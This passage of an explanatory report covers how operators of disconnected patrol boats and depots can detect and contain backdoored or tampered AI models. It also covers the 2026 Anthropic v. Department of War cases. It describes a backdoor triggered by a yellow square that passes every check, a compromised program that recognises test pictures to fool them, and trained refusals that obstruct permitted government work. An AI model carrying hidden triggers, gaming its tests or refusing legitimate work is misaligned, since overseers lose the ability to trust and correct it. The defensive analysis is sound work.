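Known-answer tests therefore work well for finding crude damage, such as a failing memory chip or the wrong file, but are likely to miss changes that affect few inputs. The Apple edit would have been easy to find. If the stored inputs had behaved like the researchers' eight, one test would have had an 88 per cent chance of exposing the edit, and two tests would have had a 98 per cent chance.

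Comparing the model's scores as well as its final answers makes the tests more sensitive. If tampering lowers the score for "launch" from 0.95 to 0.91, the answer stays the same but the scores show the change. The same file on the same hardware should give the same scores each time, or very nearly, so the depot can run the pictures several times and then set a tight limit on how much the scores may differ. This helps detect altered weights that affect many pictures, but not added instructions that do nothing until the trigger appears. For the depot's language model, technicians must also switch off the random choice of words, or two runs of the same untampered model may give different answers.

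The boat can fit the tests around its normal work by running the model on one stored picture every five minutes, or 288 a day. Repeating the same 300 pictures is worthwhile because someone might tamper with the model on any day, but repetition won't reveal a change that those pictures failed to reveal the first time. At 200 KB each, 9,000 pictures take up 1.8 GB, enough for 300 new ones on each day of the mission. If a change made before departure affects one input in 1,000, the new pictures would have a 26 per cent chance of revealing it on the first day and a more than 99.9 per cent chance by the end of the mission.

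A compromised program might recognise the stored pictures and return the recorded answers. To make this harder, the boat can keep the answers in its protected processor, decrypt one picture at a time, and feed it to the program through the same route as the camera's pictures. The protected processor should also choose the order of the pictures at random.

### A model that was already poisoned

None of these checks can find a backdoor that was already in the model when the depot measured it, because the approved values were taken from the poisoned file. At sea, the chip still releases the key, a neighbouring boat confirms the measurements, and the hash of the weights in memory, checked every ten seconds, matches the approved value.

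The poisoned model also passes the known-answer tests, because the depot recorded the answers from that same model. Using the correct labels instead would make this another acceptance test, which would still need a picture with the yellow square to reveal the fault. An altered chip can also go undetected if it was already in place when the depot recorded its reference values.

Passing the checks does narrow an investigation. If a boarding party finds that the boat reported a smuggler's launch as a fishing boat, and the signed measurements and memory checks are in order, the classifier probably wasn't changed at sea. Ordinary error is still possible, but investigators should also look for a fault in the approved model, which every other boat carrying the same file may share.

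## What limits the harm when every check has missed the compromise?

Suppose the classifier has passed every test, scan and hash check but still contains the yellow-square backdoor. Other parts of the boat can limit the damage by restricting what a wrong answer can cause. These restrictions apply equally to poisoning, tampering and ordinary error, because they work even if nobody knows the model is bad.

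### Run-time assurance

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A program called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted program overrides dangerous commands from a pilot or a complex controller.

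The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which has four parts:

- The **primary controller** does the work and may be too complex to verify.
- The **backup controller** does something simple and safe, such as stopping.
- The **monitor** watches for an approaching limit.
- The **decision logic** switches control from the primary controller to the backup.

Suppose that a separate navigation program uses the labels from the boat's classifier to decide which vessels to follow. The program and classifier together form the primary controller, and the backup slows the boat and holds its position. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that engineers have to limit the classifier's authority but don't have to verify it. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when they change the primary controller,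 so the depot could install a new classifier each year and keep the same backup.

The monitor has to act before the boat reaches a limit. If the boat travels at speed v, slows at a constant rate a, and takes t seconds to respond, it needs this much room to stop:

d = v²/(2a) + vt

For a boat moving at 10 metres a second, with a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared and a two-second delay, the stopping distance d is 120 metres. If the boat is 50 metres inside its patrol area and heading for the edge, it cannot stop before crossing it.

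The backup is useless if an intruder can switch it off. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that runs the neural network under Linux in one isolated section of a computer and puts the monitor, backup, sensors and motor controls in another. The researchers tested it on a pendulum and a small rover, where the backup handled unsafe behaviour by the AI components. Both are much simpler than a boat among other vessels.

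Building a good backup can also be hard. The original Simplex design needs one that engineers can prove safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) proposes allowing an unverified backup and having a trusted module check each plan before relying on it. If the backup can't find a new safe plan, the vehicle follows the last one that passed.

Unnecessary interventions also cause problems. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. If a faulty reading triggered it on day 2, the boat would lose 28 days of its patrol. Their own design lets the primary controller resume, which saves the mission after a false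 alarm but also returns control to a poisoned model.

### What fixed limits can and cannot stop

Fixed limits work best against harms that a simple program can detect from measurements such as the boat's position or the number of requests it has made.

| Limit | Rule for the boat | Harm it can stop | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Stay inside the patrol area | Following a vessel into foreign waters | Ignoring a launch inside the area |
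| Rate | Request at most three interceptions a day | A flood of false alarms that ties up patrol crews | One missed launch |
| Type of action | Follow and report, but never block a vessel's path | A dangerous manoeuvre against a harmless vessel | A false report |
| Confidence | Act only on answers scored 95 per cent or higher | Acting on a doubtful label | A wrong label with a high score |

If the backdoored classifier labels a smuggler's launch as a fishing boat, the boat running it can obey all four rules and still let the launch pass. A confidence limit offers little protection because, as Nesti and colleagues note, deceptive inputs can make a network give a wrong answer with a very high score. A trainer who plants a backdoor has even more control over the score.

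A safety system can ignore labels altogether, because a vehicle can avoid an object without knowing what it is. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control. In three, the vehicle had not detected an obstacle. In the fourth, the system ignored a pedestrian after changing its classification of them. The paper's safety layer leaves out classification and finds obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a geometric algorithm whose limits engineers can work out in advance. A similar radar check would stop the boat from hitting the launch but would not correct the launch's label.

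Most run-time assurance protects the vehicle in this way. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes avoiding collisions from whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission. A navigation program that kept the boat circling in an empty corner wouldn't break any limit on where the boat can go. The people ashore need to know about such gaps. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) likewise requires an experimental aircraft's safety pilot to know which violations the system doesn't prevent.

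Even a geographic limit works only if the monitor knows where the boat is. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) addresses this problem for small drones that lose accurate satellite positioning. If the boat's position could be wrong by 500 metres, its monitor should act 620 metres from the boundary instead of 120. Hobbs and colleagues describe a separate monitor that stops the safety system from acting on failed or outdated sensor readings.

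Limits can also conflict. A boat near the edge of its permitted area may have to leave that area to avoid a collision, so its designers must decide which limit comes first. *PCARNN-DCBF* (2025) describes a gentler way to enforce a boundary on ground vehicles. The method makes the smallest correction that keeps the vehicle inside and brakes only if no correction will work.

### Limits signed before the mission

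Campbell adapts these ideas for platforms that can't contact anyone for permission. Before departure, representatives of the command, its lawyers and its safety staff each sign a package of limits. The package specifies permitted actions, places and times, and sets rate limits, such as three targeting recommendations an hour. A separate, protected component checks every action the AI proposes, and blocks and logs any that break the limits. Nobody can change these limits while the platform is disconnected, so an intruder could not widen the patrol area by radio.

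The signatures show who approved the limits, but not whether the limits are sensible. Campbell acknowledges that translating a commander's intentions or the rules for using force into machine-readable limits takes human judgement, and that the result may be incomplete. For the boat, the most useful rule may be to save a picture of every vessel that comes near, even those it labels "fishing boat", so that someone can still find a mistake later. If that label instead means "do not photograph or follow", one wrong answer hides the launch completely.

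### Authority that shrinks with time

Campbell also proposes "authority decay", which removes permissions as time passes since the platform's last successful verification. Assume that the boat's last verification was at the dock and that it has no contact afterwards:

| Time since verification | What the platform may do | What it may no longer do | Part of the patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 24 hours | Everything approved in advance | Nothing further | Day 1 |
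| 24 to 48 hours | Sense, classify and report | Recommend the use of force | Day 2 |
| 48 to 72 hours | Sense passively and report its status | Classify actively or select targets | Day 3 |
| 72 hours or more | Protect itself and send a beacon signal | Carry out any part of the mission | Days 4 to 30 |

A sound boat would classify vessels for two days and spend 27 of its 30 days doing nothing useful. At 40 vessels a day, it would report 80 instead of 1,200. If a compromised boat encounters the yellow square once every 1,000 days on average, stopping after two days cuts its chance of misreporting a vessel that carries the square from about 3 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The owner could get much the same reduction by ordering a two-day patrol.

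The owner could configure the thresholds to be ten times longer. The boat would then classify vessels for 20 days, with about a 2 per cent chance of encountering the square. In Campbell's example of a ground sensor on a 30-day mission, the target is over 90 per cent detection accuracy on the last day. Under the default schedule, the sensor would stop detecting on day 4, so it would need longer thresholds or occasional contact.

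A successful check over the boat's radio each day would restore full authority and prevent the shutdown. But relying on the radio would also let an opponent end the patrol by jamming it for three days, without touching the boat or its model.

These figures are engineering estimates. Campbell expects the checks on each decision to take about 15 milliseconds on a small processor, and he presents no experiment showing that 24, 48 and 72 hours are the right thresholds. The schedule also depends on a protected clock. If the clock shows a time before the mission began, Campbell would have the platform give up all authority.

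A more basic problem is that elapsed time is no evidence of a compromise that was present from the first hour. A poisoned classifier is as dangerous on day 1 as on day 20, yet the schedule gives it the most authority on day 1. Verifying its hash by radio would renew that authority, because the poisoned file is the one the hash was taken from. Authority decay makes more sense against tampering at sea, because the chance that someone has reached the boat rises with time.

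### A second model or sensor

A second source of information can expose a wrong label if it doesn't share the first model's flaw. For example, a yellow square doesn't affect the boat's radar, which measures speed. If the classifier labels another vessel a fishing boat but the radar shows the other vessel moving at 35 knots, the boat can mark the report as doubtful and send a picture. A smuggler who slows to eight knots would pass this check, so it restricts his speed but doesn't identify him.

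Another possibility is to run three classifiers and accept the answer that at least two give. If each is wrong with probability p and their errors are independent, the chance that two or more are wrong is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If three classifiers are each wrong, independently, on 2 per cent of vessels, at least two of them will be wrong on about 0.12 per cent. Voting can also defeat a backdoor in just one of the three. When the square appears, the backdoored model classifies the launch as a fishing boat, but the other two will both classify it correctly 96 per cent of the time and outvote it. If two of the models have the same backdoor, they will outvote the sound one whenever the square appears.

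This protection is weaker if the models are not independent. Suppose each model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of carrying a backdoor for the yellow square. If those chances are independent, the chance that two or more models carry it is about 3 in a million. If the backdoor comes from a general model or a collection of pictures that all three suppliers used, that chance rises to 1 in 1,000, over 300 times higher. A shared source is likely because few suppliers train an image model from scratch.

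Older fields of engineering have the same problem. Bansal and colleagues point out that copies of a system can't correct a fault in the algorithm they share, whereas satellite and inertial navigation can check each other because they work differently. *GURU* (2026) cites operating experience in the nuclear industry, where the main concern of this kind is software faults common to every identical copy, and design diversity is the established defence. For the boat, diversity means different general models, pictures and conversion tools, and preferably different suppliers, since three files with different names and hashes may share all of these.

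The depot can partly check whether two classifiers make independent errors by running both on the same labelled pictures. If each gets 60 of 3,000 wrong and the errors are independent, both should be wrong on only about one picture. Twenty shared errors would be a warning that the errors aren't independent. A low number wouldn't rule out a common backdoor, because two models can make unrelated ordinary mistakes and still respond to the same square.

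Two models are often enough if the boat reports their disagreements instead of settling them by vote. Two independent models that are each wrong 2 per cent of the time would disagree on about 4 per cent of vessels, or 1.6 a day. Sending pictures of those vessels would take about four and a half minutes of radio time a day. An analyst would see any launch that one model mislabelled because of a backdoor. The second model would add only 50 MB of storage. Of the safeguards here, this one probably gives the most protection for the resources it uses, provided that the second model really has a different origin.

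### Human confirmation

Rules on human judgement over force may require a person to approve an action, but this isn't necessarily safer than relying on a second model. A reviewer who sees only "fishing boat, 97 per cent" has nothing to compare the answer with, so their approval adds no new evidence. They need the picture, the radar track or some other information that didn't come from the classifier.

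National Defense University's *Losing the Loop* warns that people defer to the outputs of a system they see as reliable, and that supervisors can slip into passive monitoring. It recommends structured points for intervention and enforced reviews. The command centre could ask its analyst to name the vessel before seeing the classifier's answer. It could also mix in a few deliberately mislabelled pictures and count how many the analyst catches.

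Having an officer confirm each interception can also catch only false alarms. The officer can look at the picture and cancel the interception if the classifier has mistaken a fishing boat for a smuggler's launch. But when the classifier labels a launch as a fishing boat, the system proposes no interception, so the officer has nothing to confirm. A backdoor that hides vessels therefore bypasses a rule that requires confirmation only before an interception.

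Random inspection partly closes this gap. If a patrol crew inspects a random one in 20 reported fishing boats, a smuggler whose trigger always works still has a 5 per cent chance of being inspected on each trip, and about a 40 per cent chance over ten trips. This takes a lot of crew time and requires a crew nearby.

A mechanic at the depot can check the language model's answer against a manual, but only if the manual is a separate copy, because a false passage in the model's own document collection would confirm the mistake. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis describe human review as costly and dependent on the reviewer's expertise and workflow. It therefore makes sense to require a check against a paper manual or by a second mechanic only for the few answers that could wreck an engine or injure someone.

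### After the boat returns

Logs are useful to investigators only if nobody has rewritten them. Campbell proposes a tamper-evident log that records every decision, blocked action and override, using a chain of hashes like the one in measured boot. An intruder who takes full control on day 12 could recalculate the whole chain, so the boat should send the latest hash ashore each day. Any change to entries from before day 12 would then conflict with the hash already stored ashore. The chain doesn't show that an entry was true when the boat wrote it.

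Campbell estimates about 1.8 MB of run-time storage a day, or 54 MB for the patrol. The pictures take more space but are much more valuable. If the boat saves one picture of each of the 1,200 vessels, the depot can run a classifier of different origin on them all. If that classifier disagrees with the boat's on 4 per cent, an analyst can examine the 48 disputed pictures in eight minutes, at ten seconds each. Pooling the pictures from every returning boat also restores some of the cloud correlation that was missing at sea, though too late to stop the launch.

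When a platform reconnects, Campbell's procedure is to upload the logs, review departures from the limits, verify the model and renew the platform's authority. The renewal should come last, or a suspect platform could leave again with full permissions.

If anything looks wrong, technicians should quarantine the boat by keeping its computer off other networks and its drives out of other machines. They should save the contents of memory and the signed measurements before turning the power off, because doing so may erase the only trace of tampering. If the fault is in the approved file, the quarantine has to cover every boat with that file's hash in its records.

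The depot should keep the exact model, with its weights, graph, label list and settings, and the program that ran it. It should also keep the boat's computer if the cause might be in a chip. Repairing, retraining or reconverting the model can remove or hide the behaviour under investigation, so a copy changed in any of these ways is no substitute. Investigators should work on copies of the original.

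The owner then has to decide which past reports to distrust:

| What investigators find | Reports to distrust |
|---|---|
| Someone changed the model at sea | That boat's reports since the last check known to be good |
| The approved file has a backdoor with an unknown trigger | Reports from every boat that carried the file, since it entered service |
| The approved file has a backdoor that responds to a yellow square | Reports on vessels whose pictures show the square or something like it |
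| The depot's language model used a false manual | Answers given while that manual was in the collection |

If 200 boats carried the same bad classifier for one patrol each, 240,000 reports would be in doubt. Checking every picture at ten seconds each would take one person 667 hours. If a different classifier disagreed with 4 per cent of the labels, checking only those pictures would take 27 hours, but could miss a flaw that both models share. If the boats saved only their short reports, not the pictures, nobody could recheck the labels, and the owner would have to treat all 240,000 reports as unreliable.

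The owner also has to trace where the reports went. Analysts may have used them to plan patrol routes, and the supplier may have used the labels to train the next classifier. The supplier has to remove any pictures labelled by the bad model from that training set, or the new classifier may learn the same backdoor.

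## Who must check the model, and what did the Anthropic case decide?

These checks take time and money, and the boat's supplier and its owner may each expect the other to do them. Laws and official guidance in the United States and the European Union partly settle who must do them, though only some of these texts are binding.

### Binding rules and voluntary guidance

| Text | Whom it binds | Does it address operation without a link? |
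|---|---|---|
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | The Pentagon, and suppliers through their contracts | No separate rules |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | The Pentagon | Indirectly, through limits on each engagement |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems outside military use | No separate rules |
| NSA and CISA guidance on AI data security | Nobody | No, and some of its advice assumes regular monitoring |
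| NIST AI 100-2e2025 | Nobody | No |

The US defence authorisation act became law in December 2025. Section 1512 gave the Department of Defense 180 days to adopt a policy on the security of its AI systems, covering threats such as model tampering and supply-chain attacks. Section 1513 calls for a security framework for AI that contractors supply, including protection against data poisoning. The department must then write this framework into its purchasing rules. The boat's supplier would have no duty under the framework until its contract included the new terms. The policy and a progress report to Congress on the framework were both due in June 2026, so a supplier should ask its contracting officer which terms now apply. Section 1533 sets a deadline of June 2027 for a common method of assessing AI models across the department.

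The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 covers weapons with some autonomy in selecting or engaging targets. It requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and further tests after changes to the system. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get operator input before continuing. A jammed weapon can't get that input, so in effect it has to stop. The 2012 version explicitly addressed lost communications, barring semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets when the link failed. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't apply to a patrol boat that only observes and reports.

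Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and deceptive inputs. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them, so it does not cover a navy's boat. A controller that keeps an electricity or water supply safe would count as high-risk.

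In guidance published in May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies recommend recording where data came from, checking its hash and signing each revision. They also advise operators to monitor a model's inputs and outputs for drift, a gradual departure from its training data. This monitoring is harder over a poor link. NIST's taxonomy reviews the known defences and gives suppliers and buyers common names for attacks, but it does not set a test that a model must pass.

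None of these texts specifies how many pictures the depot should test or which scanner it should run. Two court cases in 2026 dealt in more detail with what a supplier can do to a model after delivery and what the buyer can check beforehand.

### The dispute over Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used a version named Claude Gov since March 2025. Claude Gov's terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

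In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth replied that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it.

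An Anthropic executive added to the distrust by questioning Claude's use in a military operation while talking to another Pentagon supplier. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

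On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. In early March, Hegseth issued two formal decisions, each under a different statute. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation unprecedented. Anthropic challenged one decision in California and the other in Washington.

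### Could Anthropic reach the deployed model?

The government's original case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. In a declaration on 17 March, he said it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter the model or shut it off.

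Anthropic answered with declarations from two senior staff, who said the company only delivers the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Once deployed, the model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't access the scores and the monitor can't affect the model's answers. Anthropic also can't patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, and the Pentagon has to install it in place of the old one.

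A week after his first declaration, Michael filed another that left out the claim about a shutdown and discussed only the risk in new versions. In later filings, the government called the threat "model poisoning" and argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future version to reflect its own moral and policy views, whatever the contract allowed. The government wrote that the department's "true concern" was not whether the company could reach the deployed model in real time.

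On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic lacked access to its deployed models. She relied on Anthropic's declarations, which the government did not rebut, rather than on an independent inspection of the networks. The finding is still useful for the air-gapped depot, because a supplier with no connection to the depot can't switch the model off or edit its weights. The remaining risks therefore lie in the file the depot accepts and the people who handle it.

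The judge also considered how new Claude models are tested. Before the Pentagon approves a model, its own staff and outside cloud providers give the model prompts that imitate the intended work and compare its answers with reference results and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations. The government offered no evidence that the evaluations would miss a weakness planted by Anthropic, and it did not claim that its audit of the models already in use had found anything malicious.

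The judge decided on the evidence before her, and her ruling doesn't establish that such tests would find a backdoor. A model whose backdoor has a rare trigger can pass tests that use prompts imitating ordinary work. The tests have the same weakness for models from every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so replacing Claude with a competitor's model wouldn't remove the need to check for backdoors.

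### Two statutes, two outcomes

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do, besides sabotage | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the risk require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
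| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

Judge Lin read the statute before her as aimed at "covert acts or hacks". Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and she found no reasoned basis for inferring a risk of sabotage from its firm bargaining. She observed that many technology suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update, so that possibility did not set Anthropic apart. She also cited the government's conduct. Days before the designation, Hegseth had suggested using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and the day after it, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

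The judge ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and fair procedure, and that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures, which the statute requires him to do. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has broader wording. In April, the court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against interference in the supply of AI during an active military conflict.

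At the May hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned of a real prospect of "new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that distrusted the model could simply stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Two of the three judges were more concerned about the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas calling the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box".

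In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. He relied on Anthropic's own account of how it trains Claude. The company builds in refusals of some requests, such as those for help with biological or nuclear weapons, and trains the model to follow a written set of principles. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The restrictions and the dispute over the overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

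The majority held that training restrictions into a model "manipulates" its design and operation in the ordinary sense of the word. It said the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges accepted that the company had noble intentions. They also had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower statute.

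The majority also accepted the Pentagon's reasons for a complete exclusion. The National Law Review explains that reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty, so Hegseth did not have to conduct such a review. The judges found that Anthropic had a fair chance to contest the decision after he made it, and that the company lost the work because it refused a contract term, not because of its public statements on AI safety.

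Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because it comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith. As an ordinary example, the National Law Review says a developer that can send out software updates could count as a risk, because an update can change how a program works.

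Part of the evidence about refusals is weaker than the majority's summary suggests. One incident involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. According to the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem and, apart from the negotiations over its terms, had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. The incident shows that trained restrictions can obstruct legitimate work, but it is poor evidence of how often Claude Gov would do so.

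### Requests for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary before all of its judges. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports that the company warned that American firms could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

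The government opposed the rehearing petition on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In the California case, both sides had agreed to pause the government's appeal against an earlier temporary order until the Washington ruling.

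### Stated restrictions and hidden ones

Neither court found that Anthropic had poisoned Claude. The majority in Washington upheld the exclusion because of restrictions that the company describes openly. For a buyer who has to check a model, three things that the dispute brought together need different treatment:

| | Where it is | What isolation changes | How the buyer can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
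| Contract restriction | In the terms of use | The supplier can't see whether the buyer complies | By reading the contract |
| Trained restriction that the supplier discloses | In the weights | Nothing, the model still refuses | By requesting the tasks concerned and counting refusals |
| Covert backdoor | In the weights | Nothing, the trigger still works | By tests and scans that may miss it |

Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare were contract restrictions, and the California court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. A similar ban in the contract for the depot's language model would not by itself make the model refuse anything. The depot would have to comply with the ban or find another supplier.

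A disclosed restriction in the weights is much easier to test than a backdoor, because the testers know which requests to try. Suppose the supplier says that the depot's model refuses questions about making explosives, and the testers worry that it might also refuse questions about the boat's distress flares. If it refuses 2 per cent of such questions, 150 independent ones have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^150) of producing at least one refusal. The same 150 questions would probably not reveal a backdoor that changes a tightening torque when an unusual phrase appears.

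A refusal is also easier to notice in use than a false answer. A mechanic who gets no answer can open the paper manual, but has no reason to do so after getting a plausible but false torque. Restrictions can still do harm on a disconnected platform, because the crew can't ask the supplier to change the model. Michael said that Anthropic had offered the Pentagon exceptions to its two bans if officials phoned for permission at the time. The crew of a boat under radio silence couldn't make that call, so the boat's owner would have to settle any exception before departure.

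A supplier might, without malice, train a new version to be more cautious and leave the change out of its release notes. The depot can check for this by asking both the old and new versions the same few hundred maintenance questions and comparing their refusals. The majority's concern that a model might not perform as needed is reasonable here, even if the supplier means well. But if the depot called every unexpected refusal "poisoning", its investigators would look for an attacker when the supplier could explain the change.

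### Dependence on each new version

An isolated buyer still depends on the supplier every time it accepts a new model. The California court found that the Pentagon controls when it installs future versions of Claude, so the Pentagon can test each version first or decline it. The depot can likewise test or refuse the files its courier brings.

Suppose each new version has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a backdoor that the depot's checks miss. If the depot installs four versions a year for five years, the chance that at least one of the 20 contains such a backdoor is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2 per cent. If it keeps one version throughout, the chance is 0.1 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and an old version keeps its known faults, so the depot should consider whether each release's corrections justify testing and trusting a new version.

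The networks in the Anthropic case kept the supplier out, but the Pentagon's own staff could still use the model every day, notice odd answers and replace it. The boat at sea is cut off from both the supplier and its owner.

In March, the Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The owner of isolated equipment could miss such a deadline if nobody visits the equipment in time. The owner would also first have to know which equipment contains the model. The National Law Review notes that Claude may be embedded in other companies' software, and a bill of materials should show where it is.

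### Dividing the work

The EU AI Act divides legal responsibility most clearly, although it doesn't apply to purely military systems. The provider, who develops a high-risk system or markets it under its own name, must meet the security requirements of Article 15. The deployer, who uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A water company that retrained its safety controller could therefore become responsible for the security of the whole system, including parts it did not build.

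For the boat, a contract could divide the work according to what each side can actually see and control:

| Matter | Supplier | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Controls its sources and records them | Asks for the records and rejects models without them |
| Trained restrictions | Lists them with every release | Tries its own mission tasks and reports refusals |
| Final file | Provides the original for comparison | Tests, scans and signs the file it will load |
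| New versions | Explains each change and keeps the old version available | Decides when to install and repeats the tests |
| Faults found later | Warns every customer that has the model | Recalls its platforms and reviews their reports |

The operator's tests will add more if the operator chooses its test pictures separately from the supplier's. A small operator without the staff to run a scanner or prepare painted markings could pay an outside laboratory, as long as the laboratory doesn't depend on the supplier for business and tests the exact file the boat will load.

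Some suppliers will refuse to hand over weights or training records because they regard them as trade secrets. The operator can then ask to have someone both sides trust inspect them on the supplier's premises. If the supplier refuses that too, the operator can rely only on behavioural tests, and should either choose another model or limit this one to tasks where a wrong answer does little harm.
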